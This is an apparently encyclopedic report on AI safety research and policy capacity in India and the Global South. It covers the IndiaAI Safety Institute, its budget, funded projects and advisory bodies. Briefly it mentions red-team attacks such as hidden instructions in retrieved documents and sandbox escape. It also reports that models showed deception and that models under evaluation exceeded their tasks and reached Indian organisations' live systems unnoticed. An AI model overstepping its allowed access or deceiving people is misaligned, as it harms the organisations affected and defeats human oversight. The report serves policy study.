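# AI safety research and policy capacity in India and the wider Global South

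## What counts as AI safety capacity, and why the definition is disputed

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The field developed mainly in the United States and Britain, close to the companies that build the most capable models, and most of its organisations are still there. Smaller and newer communities exist in India, Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. India's government announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025, and local groups run courses and fellowships in several other countries. Capacity here means the people, institutions, money, computing power and access that a country needs to do safety work repeatedly.

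A country's AI safety capacity depends on what counts as safety work. India ranks fifth in the world on a broad count of research articles but does not appear in a narrow count of organisations. The difference stems from a dispute about which harms the field should address.

### The terms

In the narrow sense, AI safety is work to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), dangerous-capability testing (such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon) and research on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. The broad sense also includes harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, fraud and failures in local languages.

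The broad sense has become more common. Georgetown University researchers chose it when they counted the world's safety research in 2024, over a definition limited to existential risks (those to humanity's survival or long-term future). Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the field had criticized widening the term to include bias, while others had praised it.

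Most Indian centres and government programmes, such as the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, call work on fairness, explanation, privacy and accountability "responsible AI". This work overlaps with both senses of safety. Research on why a model gave a certain answer helps a bank explain a refused loan, and helps a laboratory check whether its model is deceiving it. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a centre does narrow-sense work.

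The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines by socioeconomic marginalisation and racialisation as well as by region. Both terms cover China, whose AI industry is far larger than any other in the group, so China can account for most of a Global South total.

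An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests AI models and develops ways to measure their risks. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* traces the design to a taskforce that Britain set up in April 2023 and later turned into its AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained commitments from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to let the British government evaluate their models before release. The United States announced an institute in November 2023, Japan followed in early 2024, and India is among the countries that followed later. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* dates the international network of such institutes to May 2024. The British and American bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards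 and Innovation.

Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research field grows. It includes reading groups, fellowships and career advice. A country can have plenty of field-building and very little research, because a person who finishes a course still needs a research job.

### What capacity consists of

Suppose a team in Chennai wants to know whether a new American model gives dangerous chemistry advice more readily in Tamil than in English. The team needs people who know Tamil, chemistry and how to test language models, preferably including someone who has run such a test before and can supervise the others. It needs an institution that will employ them after the first grant ends, sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer and keep the dangerous test questions off the public internet. It also needs money for salaries and the fees for querying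 the model.

The need for computing power varies. A team studying a model that runs on the developer's servers may need only a laptop and a budget, but retraining an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to see how easily its safeguards can be removed requires access to expensive processors.

Model access limits what the team can learn. The public sees only the finished product with all its filters in place. Only the developer can provide a model before release or a version without the filters, and the team cannot buy either one. Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the institutes' access rests on voluntary arrangements with the companies. The last part is a route into government, meaning an official who will read the result and has some power to act on it through procurement rules, a warning to hospitals or a complaint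 to the company.

A gap in any of these parts can leave the others unused. Okolo and Raji describe universities across the Global Majority that now offer AI courses but lack advanced computing resources, updated curricula and specialised teachers. Graduates then leave for countries where large companies pay more, and the universities lose potential teachers.

### How many people work on AI safety

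The most recent worldwide headcount, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 620 in technical research at 68 active organisations and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy at 45. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. Both figures lean towards the narrow sense because they are based on organisations that focus on the risks of advanced AI or contribute substantially to that work.

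The 2025 figure is rough because its compiler searched for organisations online and estimated each one's staff from its website. This method misses academics who work on safety outside recognised groups. The compiler estimated ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number of technical staff at about 18. Other errors inflate the total, which can include staff at broad ethics institutes who rarely work on advanced AI.

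The count has no regional breakdown, but sorting its entries by home country gives a crude one. The only organisations from the Global South are five Chinese ones, with about 45 people in all, or 4 per cent of the total. India, Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia have no entries. The Chinese number is doubtful. It includes ten people at the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, an account of a later mapping project, describes as a network with no staff and almost no budget. But it omits several Chinese research groups.

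The zeros for the other regions should also be read with care. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) names the ILINA Program and AI Safety Cape Town in Africa, AI Safety Asia, impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia, none of which is on the list. Some may have been missed because they are small, and others may do more training than research. The 4 per cent figure depends on who made the list and where they looked, so the actual share of the world's safety workforce outside North America and Europe is unknown, though it is probably small.

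In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, tried to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and annual spending. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year, which may provide a better count. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* also explains why such counts go wrong. One person held senior positions at four organisations, and some charities spend only part of their budget on AI. Many websites were made by someone who "got excited one weekend" and then did nothing more, so a list of a country's groups can be a poor guide to its capacity.

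AI companies also have few people who focus on making the technology safe. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### India on the broad count and the narrow one

Publication counts suggest a much larger field. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. According to its *Still a drop in the bucket*, these made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research.

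The total depends on a deliberately wide definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as research that helps AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, once in real use. This includes work on alignment, bias, explainability and robustness (a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious). A paper that explains the output of a crop-disease classifier would count just as much as one on deceptive behaviour in a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time). Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning would not count, although privacy is a standard part of responsible AI. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, then trained a classifier to sort the rest, and ETO asks readers to treat the results as estimates.

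India does well on this measure. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives these figures for the five countries with the most articles. The fourth column is calculated by division from the two before it.

| Country | Articles | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share of own output | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% | 35.5 |
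| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 13% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4% | 13 |

India's yearly output grew by 1,481 per cent over the period, compared with 66 per cent for the United States. India published more than Canada, France or Japan.

India's citation average is low partly because most Indian articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. Their age does not explain why so few are highly cited, because ETO selects the top tenth of articles within each publication year. An average country would have 10 per cent of its articles in that group, and India has 4 per cent. Indian research is also spread across many institutions, none of which is among the world's ten most productive organisations. Microsoft, in tenth place, published 326 articles.

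India ranks fifth by the count of 2,327 articles but does not register in the headcount. Both results are correct for what they measure. The article count includes a lot of work unrelated to catastrophic risk, while the headcount leaves out professors who do relevant work under another name. A minister can therefore cite a real number to present India as a leader in AI safety, and a student can cite another to complain that the country has no safety jobs.

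### The dispute over which risks count

Critics of the narrow sense object to where the field's attention and resources go and to whose worries it reflects. Okolo raised all three objections in February 2025, when she introduced a series of commentaries at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She argued that the field gives too much attention to speculative existential risks and too little to harms that people already suffer, and that its assumptions serve institutions in high-income countries. She noted that widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) assume knowledge of American law, politics and culture.

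According to Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, the series aims to "counter Western-centric assumptions in AI safety". Its contributors use "safety" broadly. Ben Kereopa-Yorke wrote about the environmental costs of AI infrastructure for Pacific island nations, and Craig Ramlal about the safety policies that Caribbean states need. The series also includes people who work on AI safety in the narrower sense. Okolo's introduction announced a piece on technical safety work in Africa by Grace Chege, a researcher at ILINA. The series has less to offer on India because South Asia was not among the five regions it began with.

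Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, makes the charge about attention most clearly. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses the system on a particular population. Safety institutes mostly test for model risks, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception and unsafe autonomy. A model can pass all these tests and still do harm in a place where nobody tested it. Orembo cites a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which describes machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

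She also argues that a transparency report protects people only if a journalist reads it, a regulator follows it up and a court can order a change. Where those institutions are weak, the same report may protect nobody. This objection is stronger than the complaint about benchmarks, because a better test set would not resolve it.

The claim that work on catastrophic harms takes resources from work on present ones is less well supported. Neither Okolo nor Orembo gives an example of a grant or post that shifted in this way. AI safety, broadly defined, receives such a small share of AI research that both kinds of safety work lose far more resources to the effort to make systems more powerful than to each other. They may still compete within a single ministry or university, where one small team has to choose what to test first.

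Where the people in the headcount are located gives the critics some support on the question of whose worries count. So do remarks made at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan said a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, and that Costa Rica's science minister argued that concentrated infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about risk. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists a different set of risks. Okolo and Raji describe its four groups as environmental, system-level (such as bias and breaches of data protection), structural (such as unemployment and unequal access to AI) and risks to African values.

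Those who defend catastrophic-risk work in the South reply that a catastrophe would harm people there too. An engineered pathogen would cross borders and do more damage where hospitals are few. An attack that shuts down payment systems would hurt a country with little spare capacity for longer. The UN panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of its structural weaknesses and its dependence on foreign technology. Orembo uses this finding against the present safety agenda, but it also supports the case for catastrophic-risk work. The risks are also harder to call "speculative" now. At Geneva, scientists told delegates that frontier models had already shown an ability to deceive people, and Orembo herself calls such concerns legitimate.

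The defenders also argue that Southern governments can influence how others manage these risks. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported that some experts expected the network of safety institutes to set global standards, while others expected looser norms that governments would consider when revising their own rules. A country outside the network would have to accept the result. Orembo agrees that countries that stay out give up a chance to shape the agenda. This influence is limited, because a government without a leading AI company on its territory cannot compel one to hand over an unreleased model.

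In India, the argument intensified after the 2026 AI Impact Summit, when commentators said the country had moved away from frontier risks. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras disputes this in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment. The interview also covers what it means for India that two countries hold the most capable models. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian author, takes up the same question for its region and asks what work on existential risk would look like if it also addressed the region's needs.

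The two camps have less need to compete when the same capacity can serve both. For example, a team that tests models in Hindi or Indonesian can use the same staff and equipment to check both medical advice and refusals of weapons-related requests. Okolo announced a contribution on Southeast Asia by Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon that was to recommend similar multilingual tests. But dealing with a welfare system that offers no appeal requires lawyers and fieldworkers, and computing hardware will not help them much.

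### Gradual disempowerment as a meeting point

One candidate for common ground is the gradual disempowerment argument, which Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues published in January 2025. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Each time AI takes over one of these roles, an institution has less reason to serve people. A government funded by automated firms could ignore its citizens, much as some oil states do now. These losses would compound, because people with less income have less political power to change the rules. The result would be catastrophic in the narrow sense, because humanity would permanently lose its influence over its own future. This could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to automate, without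 a sudden disaster or machines that plot against their makers.

The early stages of gradual disempowerment look much like Orembo's examples. A credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, or a digital identity scheme that nobody can refuse, already prevents people from influencing decisions that affect them. The concept therefore partly answers the complaint that catastrophic-risk research has nothing to do with present life. It gives safety researchers a reason to care about a missing right of appeal and welfare activists a reason to consider where the trend could lead.

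The argument does not settle who gets the money. A foundation could fund ten theorists of gradual disempowerment in London and leave the medical translation model untested. The argument also assumes that people have some leverage to lose. A street trader who pays no income tax and cannot afford a court case already has little leverage, and her trouble comes from a ministry or lender that happens to use AI. Orembo's objection to safety rules that assume working institutions also applies here.

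The argument is about humanity as a whole, but it could be extended to cover the critics' concern with differences between countries, including which people lose first. A country that imports its AI may lose the wages and income tax of the workers the AI replaces, while the profits and the tax on them go abroad. Its government would then have less money to cushion the change than the government of a country that exports AI. The extended argument would give India or Kenya its own reason to study the problem, and economists and political scientists there could do so without special access to any model. Their papers might not count as safety capacity, though, because ETO's definition excludes research on how the large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise governments, on the grounds that the effect is too indirect.

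## The IndiaAI Safety Institute: design, budget and present state

India's government plans to use the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test AI models, commission research on their risks and take part in international discussions of AI safety. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (one crore is ten million). In September 2026, almost 20 months after the institute was announced, the mission was still advertising for someone to help design it.

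### The consultation and the announcement

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the mission, was consulting on an institute by October 2024. Ikigai Law, a law firm that held its own round table on the subject, reports in *India's AI Safety Institute* that the ministry wanted views on the institute's scope, structure and role. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, expected it to form part of Safe and Trusted AI, one of the mission's seven "pillars", or areas of work. Charities also responded, including the Digital Empowerment Foundation in *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024).

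Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked in December 2024 whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select its members. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave a single reply to all four parts of the question, printed in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He described the mission's pillars at length and mentioned a consultation session on the institute's framework, scope and operating model, but addressed neither of these points.

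Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, together with more than 18,000 processors for rent and a call for Indian-built AI models. In *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), MeitY promised research that would use Indian data and suit the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. The IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute. The release gave no budget, staff number or opening date for it.

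On 9 May 2025 the mission invited organisations to partner with the institute, and it later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. IndiaAI, the division that carries out the mission for the ministry, wrote in the invitation that the institute "has been established". It gave the institute four tasks: research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems; frameworks and guidelines for governing AI; training; and preparing India for "next-generation AI systems". That preparation could cover catastrophic risks, but IndiaAI did not explain what it would involve.

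### What the job advertisements left open

A year passed before the mission advertised for a director. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) describes a contract post in New Delhi, with a deadline of 2 June 2026. The first duty is to lead the institute, "including finalisation of its scope of work". The director would also establish the partnerships with universities, companies and civil society, recruit a team of researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and oversee the testing of models. Any new head might have to recruit, but the unsettled scope of work suggests that the institute had not been fully at work during that year.

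The institute's scope will determine which sense of safety it adopts. The director's duties include model evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring emerging risks worldwide. All three could cover the risks that AI systems help people make weapons or escape human control. But IndiaAI also wants work suited to India's "unique challenges" and the needs of the developing world, which a director could use to justify devoting the whole programme to bias and language failures.

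The mission's own leadership changed just after the deadline. On 5 June, the mission announced that Saurabh Vijay had become chief executive and Sudeep Shrivastava chief operating officer (Asianet Newsable, *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO*, 2026). The handover may have slowed the search for a director, but there is no direct evidence of this.

A second senior post followed, with a deadline of 21 September. IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) describes a role that would run the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar, including its budget and grants. One duty is to "support the establishment and build-out" of the institute, "including its institutional design". Institutional design covers basic matters such as whether the institute will be a separate legal body and who its head will report to. The general manager would also lead model evaluation and build partnerships.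 The director's duties include both of these too, and IndiaAI did not explain how the two officials would divide the work.

The National e-Governance Division (NeGD), the part of the ministry that manages digital public services, was more specific about what it wanted. It sought one safety researcher by 23 August 2026. NeGD's *AI Safety Researcher* (2026) lists attacks the researcher would try, such as hiding instructions in documents that an AI system retrieves, or getting an AI agent to break out of its sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). The researcher would test the government's own systems before deployment and contribute security requirements to the government's purchasing documents.

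This post offers a clear way to influence government decisions, because NeGD buys and runs the systems in question. Its methods also overlap with those of narrow-sense safety research. But the researcher would work on services such as fraud scoring and face recognition, and would have no general duty to examine the foreign models that Indians use every day.

### Launched in 2025, not yet constituted in 2026

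Indian officials' descriptions of the institute are hard to reconcile. EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* reproduces an interview that Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave around the 2026 AI Impact Summit. He said that with the institute's launch in January 2025, India had "created a dedicated mechanism" for the safe use of AI. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already working to build safety and trust.

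Shrivastava described the institute differently on 7 October 2026. He told a telecommunications conference in New Delhi that the mission had 13 projects under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar and intended to add more after the institute's "formal constitution" (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*).

The statements are compatible if "launch" means the start of a programme and "constitution" means the legal or administrative act that creates an organisation. On this reading, the institute so far consists of a mandate, a call for partners and some vacancies, all of which the mission handles. Shrivastava's remark is better evidence of the institute's status than Modi's because it is more recent, comes from an official who helps run the mission, and agrees with the job advertisements. As of 7 October 2026, neither the appointment of a director nor an order constituting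 the institute appears to be public.

Until the institute exists as an organisation, it cannot sign its own confidentiality agreements, hold its own money or employ its own testers. The mission can do all of this for now, but the cabinet funded it for only five years from 2024. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model would want to know who will be responsible for the model when that funding ends.

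### How the hub and spokes would work

In a hub-and-spoke design, a small central office coordinates work that universities, companies and other partners carry out. To become a partner of the institute, an organisation submits a proposal of up to 20 pages, alone or with others. fundsforNGOs (2025) lists seven areas in which applicants could help: safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, training, product development, testing, and metrology (the science of measurement). A company can apply only if Indian citizens or people of Indian origin own at least 51 per cent of it and it is not a subsidiary of a foreign corporation, which rules out the Indian research laboratories of Google and Microsoft.

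Each selected partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The institute divides the work among the cells based on their expertise, what they offered to do and its own work plan. According to Kumar in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, an expert with over ten years' experience in AI must lead each cell. The cell also needs at least three technical staff, one of whom works at the ministry in New Delhi. The partner pays at least half the project's cost from its own resources.

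The cost rule favours large universities and companies. A small group working on catastrophic risks has no product to sell and would need a donor to cover its half. A more basic problem is that the institute has to allocate work under a plan, but a year after the call its future director still had to decide the scope. Rudra Chaudhuri, a foreign-policy analyst, wrote in the Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that the initiative had drawn "a range of proposals", but he did not name any partner.

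The mission also gives grants for single projects, which do not require a functioning institute. The rules in IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* show how a grant proceeds. The call is for tools that reveal how AI systems behave during cyberattacks, natural disasters or data corruption.

1. A university, research body, government organisation, start-up or company proposes a project and a budget.
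2. A committee of experts from several disciplines judges the proposal and may ask shortlisted applicants to present their work.
3. IndiaAI pays up to ₹1 crore for one year. It does not pay for computers or supply processing time, although the mission subsidises computing under another pillar.
4. The recipient reports at least every six months, submits audited accounts each year and returns any money left over.
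5. The recipient delivers a tool that others can use. IndiaAI rejects concept papers and one-off benchmarks that nobody can reuse.

The recipient owns the resulting intellectual property, and government bodies can obtain a free licence for non-commercial use. IndiaAI can also take ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty", which might worry a start-up that hopes to sell its tool.

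Some of these rules suit building software better than repeatedly testing frontier models. One year of funding pays for a test, but not for rerunning it each time a developer releases a new model. Researchers also need IndiaAI's approval before collaborating with a foreign party on the project. Since most leading developers and experienced testers are abroad, a team studying dangerous capabilities would need this approval more often than one building a bias checker for an Indian hospital.

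### The 13 funded projects

All 13 projects came from calls that opened before Vaishnaw announced the institute. The first, IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, offered ten grants under a separate scheme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence. MeitY named eight selected projects in December 2024. The second call opened that month with a deadline of 9 February 2025, according to PIB's *IndiaAI Mission calls for proposals in Second EoI Round* (2024). The call drew more than 400 proposals, AI Spectrum India reported, and a committee chose five.

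The table groups the projects by theme. Many recipients are Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's best-known public engineering universities. The similarly named IIITs specialise in information technology.

| Theme | Recipients | Project | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and forgery | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, a framework for deepfake detection and governance | 2 |
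| Deepfakes and forgery | IIT Mandi, forensic service of Himachal Pradesh | AI Vishleshak, which detects fake video and audio and forged signatures | 2 |
| Deepfakes and forgery | IIT Kharagpur | Detection of fake voices in real time | 2 |
| Bias and fairness | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data and other methods to reduce bias during training | 1 |
| Bias and fairness | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Less biased medical image analysis and diagnosis | 1 |
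| Bias and fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Center | A three-step process for certifying fairness | 1 |
| Bias and fairness | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Tests for gender bias in language models used in farming | 2 |
| Auditing and governance | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, a toolkit that involves citizens in audits of algorithms | 1 |
| Auditing and governance | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Center | Track-LLM, which addresses gaps in ways of testing language models | 1 |
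| Privacy and explanation | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Center | Privacy-preserving training that withstands attacks | 1 |
| Privacy and explanation | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable analysis of human activity in crowds, for security | 1 |
| Model content and security | IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in open-source generative models | 1 |
| Model content and security | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for generative AI | 2 |

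Seven of the 13 projects address deepfakes or bias. The published titles and descriptions do not mention catastrophic risk, and no project has the stated aim of testing for deception, dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

Two projects nevertheless use methods relevant to safety in the narrow sense. Machine unlearning removes specific knowledge from a trained model while trying to preserve its other abilities. A developer could use it to remove instructions for making a pathogen from an open-weight model. Adding a filter to such a model offers little protection because users can remove it. Unlearning can also delete someone's private data, and MeitY does not specify in its description of the Jodhpur project what the team wants to remove.

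Anvil is designed to attack a model as a hostile user would. A tester could use such a tool to check whether a model keeps refusing requests about weapons after repeated attempts to trick it, and a bank could use it to check that a chatbot does not leak account details. Whether Anvil helps with catastrophic risk will therefore depend on which tests people run with it.

The explainable-AI project in Pune is further from AI safety in the narrow sense than its label suggests. It aims to produce understandable results from systems that analyse people's behaviour in crowded places. Those results may help a security officer judge an alert, but they will reveal little about how a language model reasons. The project also shows that work labelled "responsible AI" can be a surveillance tool.

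At least four projects include a government body that might use the results. Himachal Pradesh's forensic service can try its deepfake detector on real evidence. The Telecommunication Engineering Center, which sets technical standards for telecoms, is a partner in three others. This is a strength of the grant scheme, since many academic safety tools never reach the officials who need them.

### The budget

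The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has the smallest allocation in the mission. Financial Express (2026) published the following breakdown of the five-year budget. The last column is each amount divided by the total.

| Component | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (education and training) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
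| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Safe and Trusted AI receives about one rupee in every 500. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies.

The mission allocated far more to BharatGen than to its safety pillar. BharatGen, a government-backed company that began at IIT Bombay, builds language, speech and document models for India. Free Press Journal's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* reports an allocation of ₹988.6 crore, about 48 times the safety pillar's, and mentions another report with a higher figure. Training a model costs much more than testing one, so equal budgets would make no sense, but an amount equal to 1 per cent of BharatGen's allocation would increase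 the safety pillar's budget by almost half.

Spread evenly over five years, ₹20.46 crore comes to about ₹4.1 crore a year. The full sum would pay for 20 grants at the stress-testing call's ₹1 crore limit, leaving ₹0.46 crore for an institute. If each of the 13 existing projects received ₹1 crore, about ₹7.5 crore would remain for the institute's staff, tests and partners. The actual grants may be larger or smaller.

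The ₹20.46 crore may not be what the government now expects the institute to cost. The component budgets add up exactly to the total the cabinet approved in March 2024, months before the ministry consulted on an institute, so the split probably dates from then. The institute could receive a separate budget if it is formally constituted.

The mission has also struggled to spend its budget. It had ₹551.75 crore for 2024–25, its first financial year, according to the Digital Empowerment Foundation, and spent ₹19.25 crore. The entire mission therefore spent less that year than the safety pillar's small five-year allocation. For the next year the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore and then cut the estimate to ₹800 crore. The 2026–27 budget allocates ₹1,000 crore. A bigger allocation alone would not have produced a safety institute by 2026, because the ministry also had to appoint people and decide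 what they would do.

### Comparison with the British institute

Chaudhuri thinks Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most capable in the world. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million, or about ₹1,000 crore at the exchange rate of the time. That is roughly fifty times the five-year allocation for India's whole safety pillar.

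The British institute employs its own researchers to run tests. The two posts advertised in India are for a director and a general manager, and the general manager would also run the rest of the pillar. Most of the technical staff would come from partner organisations. Ten cells of the minimum size would provide 30 technical staff, with ten at the ministry and 20 spread across the partners. That would be a respectable number, but a director would find it harder to move them between urgent tests than if they all worked for the institute.

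The difference in model access may matter more than the difference in money. The British institute now has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other developers, in addition to the pre-release testing commitments that Sunak secured. IndiaAI's call for partners and its two job advertisements do not mention access to unreleased models. According to Chaudhuri, no Indian body in government or industry works solely on independently testing the models that companies release to Indian users.

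India has some bargaining power to improve this position. It is one of the largest markets for AI, so foreign developers have a reason to cooperate. It also funds domestic models and could make testing before release a condition of that funding. When MeitY invited proposals for these models in January 2025, it listed compliance with data-protection and information-technology law and measures against bias under ethical requirements, but did not list an independent safety test.

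### The case for a thin hub and the case against it

A small central institute makes sense if the people it needs already work elsewhere. India's experts in machine learning, forensic science and local languages are scattered across universities, companies and charities, and many would not leave a permanent post for a contract job in Delhi. As partners, they can lend the institute their time and laboratories. IndiaAI says it keeps each partner's scope flexible so that the institute can change their tasks as the technology changes. Working through partners is also cheaper than building a national laboratory, and it keeps expertise spread across the country.

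Chaudhuri argues against making the institute one more "administrative unit tucked inside a ministry". He compares its importance to that of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Indian Space Research Organisation, both shaped by distinguished scientists. He writes that India's armed forces need independent tests of the AI systems they may buy, and that the country needs its own evidence if it wants to influence international standards. He believes India could set benchmarks for other developing countries, but only if it acts before others define safety for them.

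The comparison with the space programme is only partly convincing. Indian engineers could build rockets without a foreign company's permission, whereas a testing institute depends on foreign developers for access to unreleased models. But a well-known scientist with a permanent staff would have a better chance of persuading them to grant it than a general manager on a contract.

A more practical objection to the thin hub is that it makes secrets harder to keep. A developer that shares an unreleased model will want as few people as possible to have access. Access to test questions about biological weapons needs to be limited too. Each additional partner means another set of staff to check and another network to secure. If a partner sells AI products, the institute could also end up asking it to assess a competitor, which would be a conflict of interest.

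These objections have little force when a university builds a public test of medical advice in Tamil. The institute could leave such work to its partners and keep the most sensitive tests for a small permanent team at the hub. Even then, the hub would need staff and the authority to sign agreements. The delay since January 2025 is poor evidence against the hub-and-spoke design, because the ministry has funded partners' projects but has not yet set up a working hub.

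## Policy expertise in and around the Indian government

India has no single office that advises ministers on AI risk. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which is supposed to supply technical evidence, still lacked a formal constitution in October 2026. Advice therefore comes from civil servants, committees, industry associations and a few professors, and most of it passes through MeitY.

### How advice becomes policy

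The government developed its AI Governance Guidelines in the usual way. In July 2025, MeitY set up a drafting committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, and told it to review existing law, study developments abroad and take account of public comments. The ministry released the guidelines on 5 November 2025 and in April 2026 created two of the bodies the committee had recommended. The whole process took about nine months and needed no vote in parliament.

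Companies do not have to follow a recommendation until it becomes a rule. The quickest way to make it one is for MeitY to amend the rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000. In February 2026, it amended them to require platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, as Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India can also set requirements for their own industries. A new AI regulator with powers over every industry would normally need an act of parliament.

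### The 2025 guidelines and loss of control

The committee based the guidelines on seven principles, which it called sutras. One is "innovation over restraint". According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), this means that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". The committee thought existing law could deal with many AI risks. It recommended reviewing the law to find gaps, then making specific amendments.

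The committee listed loss of control as a risk, alongside misinformation, cyberattacks, bias, market concentration and threats to national security. It recommended mandatory human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control "in sensitive and critical sectors". Another principle is that people should keep meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible.

The recommendation covers places where an organisation uses AI, such as a power grid or a hospital. It fits less well when a model causes trouble before anyone has deployed it. In October 2026 CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, disclosed that AI developers had told it their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks during evaluation and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The Indian Express reported in *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* that none of the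 victims had noticed. A rule about oversight in Indian hospitals or power stations would not have bound the developers running those evaluations.

Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, credit the government for even including in its guidelines the risk that AI systems get out of control. They consider the guidelines more forward-looking than many Indian AI scholars, who worry that talk of extreme risks will draw attention away from access, affordability and control over data. But they also ask the government to develop "operational frameworks" for such systems, procedures that the guidelines left for later.

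### The two advisory bodies

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) coordinates AI policy across the government, and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises AIGEG. The official statement on AIGEG came out on 16 April 2026, although Nadkarni dates the announcement to 13 April. The membership details below come from her column and from NDTV Profit's *Govt Sets Up High-Level AI Governance Group to Steer Policy, Jobs Impact*.

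| | AIGEG | TPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ashwini Vaishnaw, minister for electronics and IT | Secretary of MeitY |
| Other officials | Jitin Prasada, junior minister (vice-chair); principal scientific adviser; chief economic adviser; chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank; secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology; a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat; secretary of MeitY (convener) | None named besides the chair |
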